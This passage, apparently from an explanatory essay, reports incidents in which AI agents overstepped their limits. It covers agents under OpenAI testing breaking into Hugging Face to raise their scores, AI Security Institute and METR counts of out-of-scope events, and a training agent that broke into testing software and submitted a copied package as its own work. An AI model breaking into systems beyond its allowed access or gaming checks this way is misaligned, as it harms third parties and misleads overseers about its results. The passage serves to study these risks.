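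Most of this is true, and better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. But poor security doesn't fully explain why the agents tried to get out. No person wanted Hugging Face's data, and the agents OpenAI was testing broke in to try to improve their scores. The attack required both human error and a harmful subgoal. Omohundro had warned of this combination when he said designers would have to be very careful.

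The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. In a July evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI reports that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that another laboratory's models caused the other 17. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

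The institute's agents, like OpenAI's, had instructions to work on cybersecurity. A skeptic could object that an agent told to hack may overstep in ways that an agent told to book flights would not. But OpenAI found a similar case in training, where it had given an agent the ordinary programming job of recreating a software package. The agent broke into the testing software, copied the original package and submitted it as its own work. It had briefly considered whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine."
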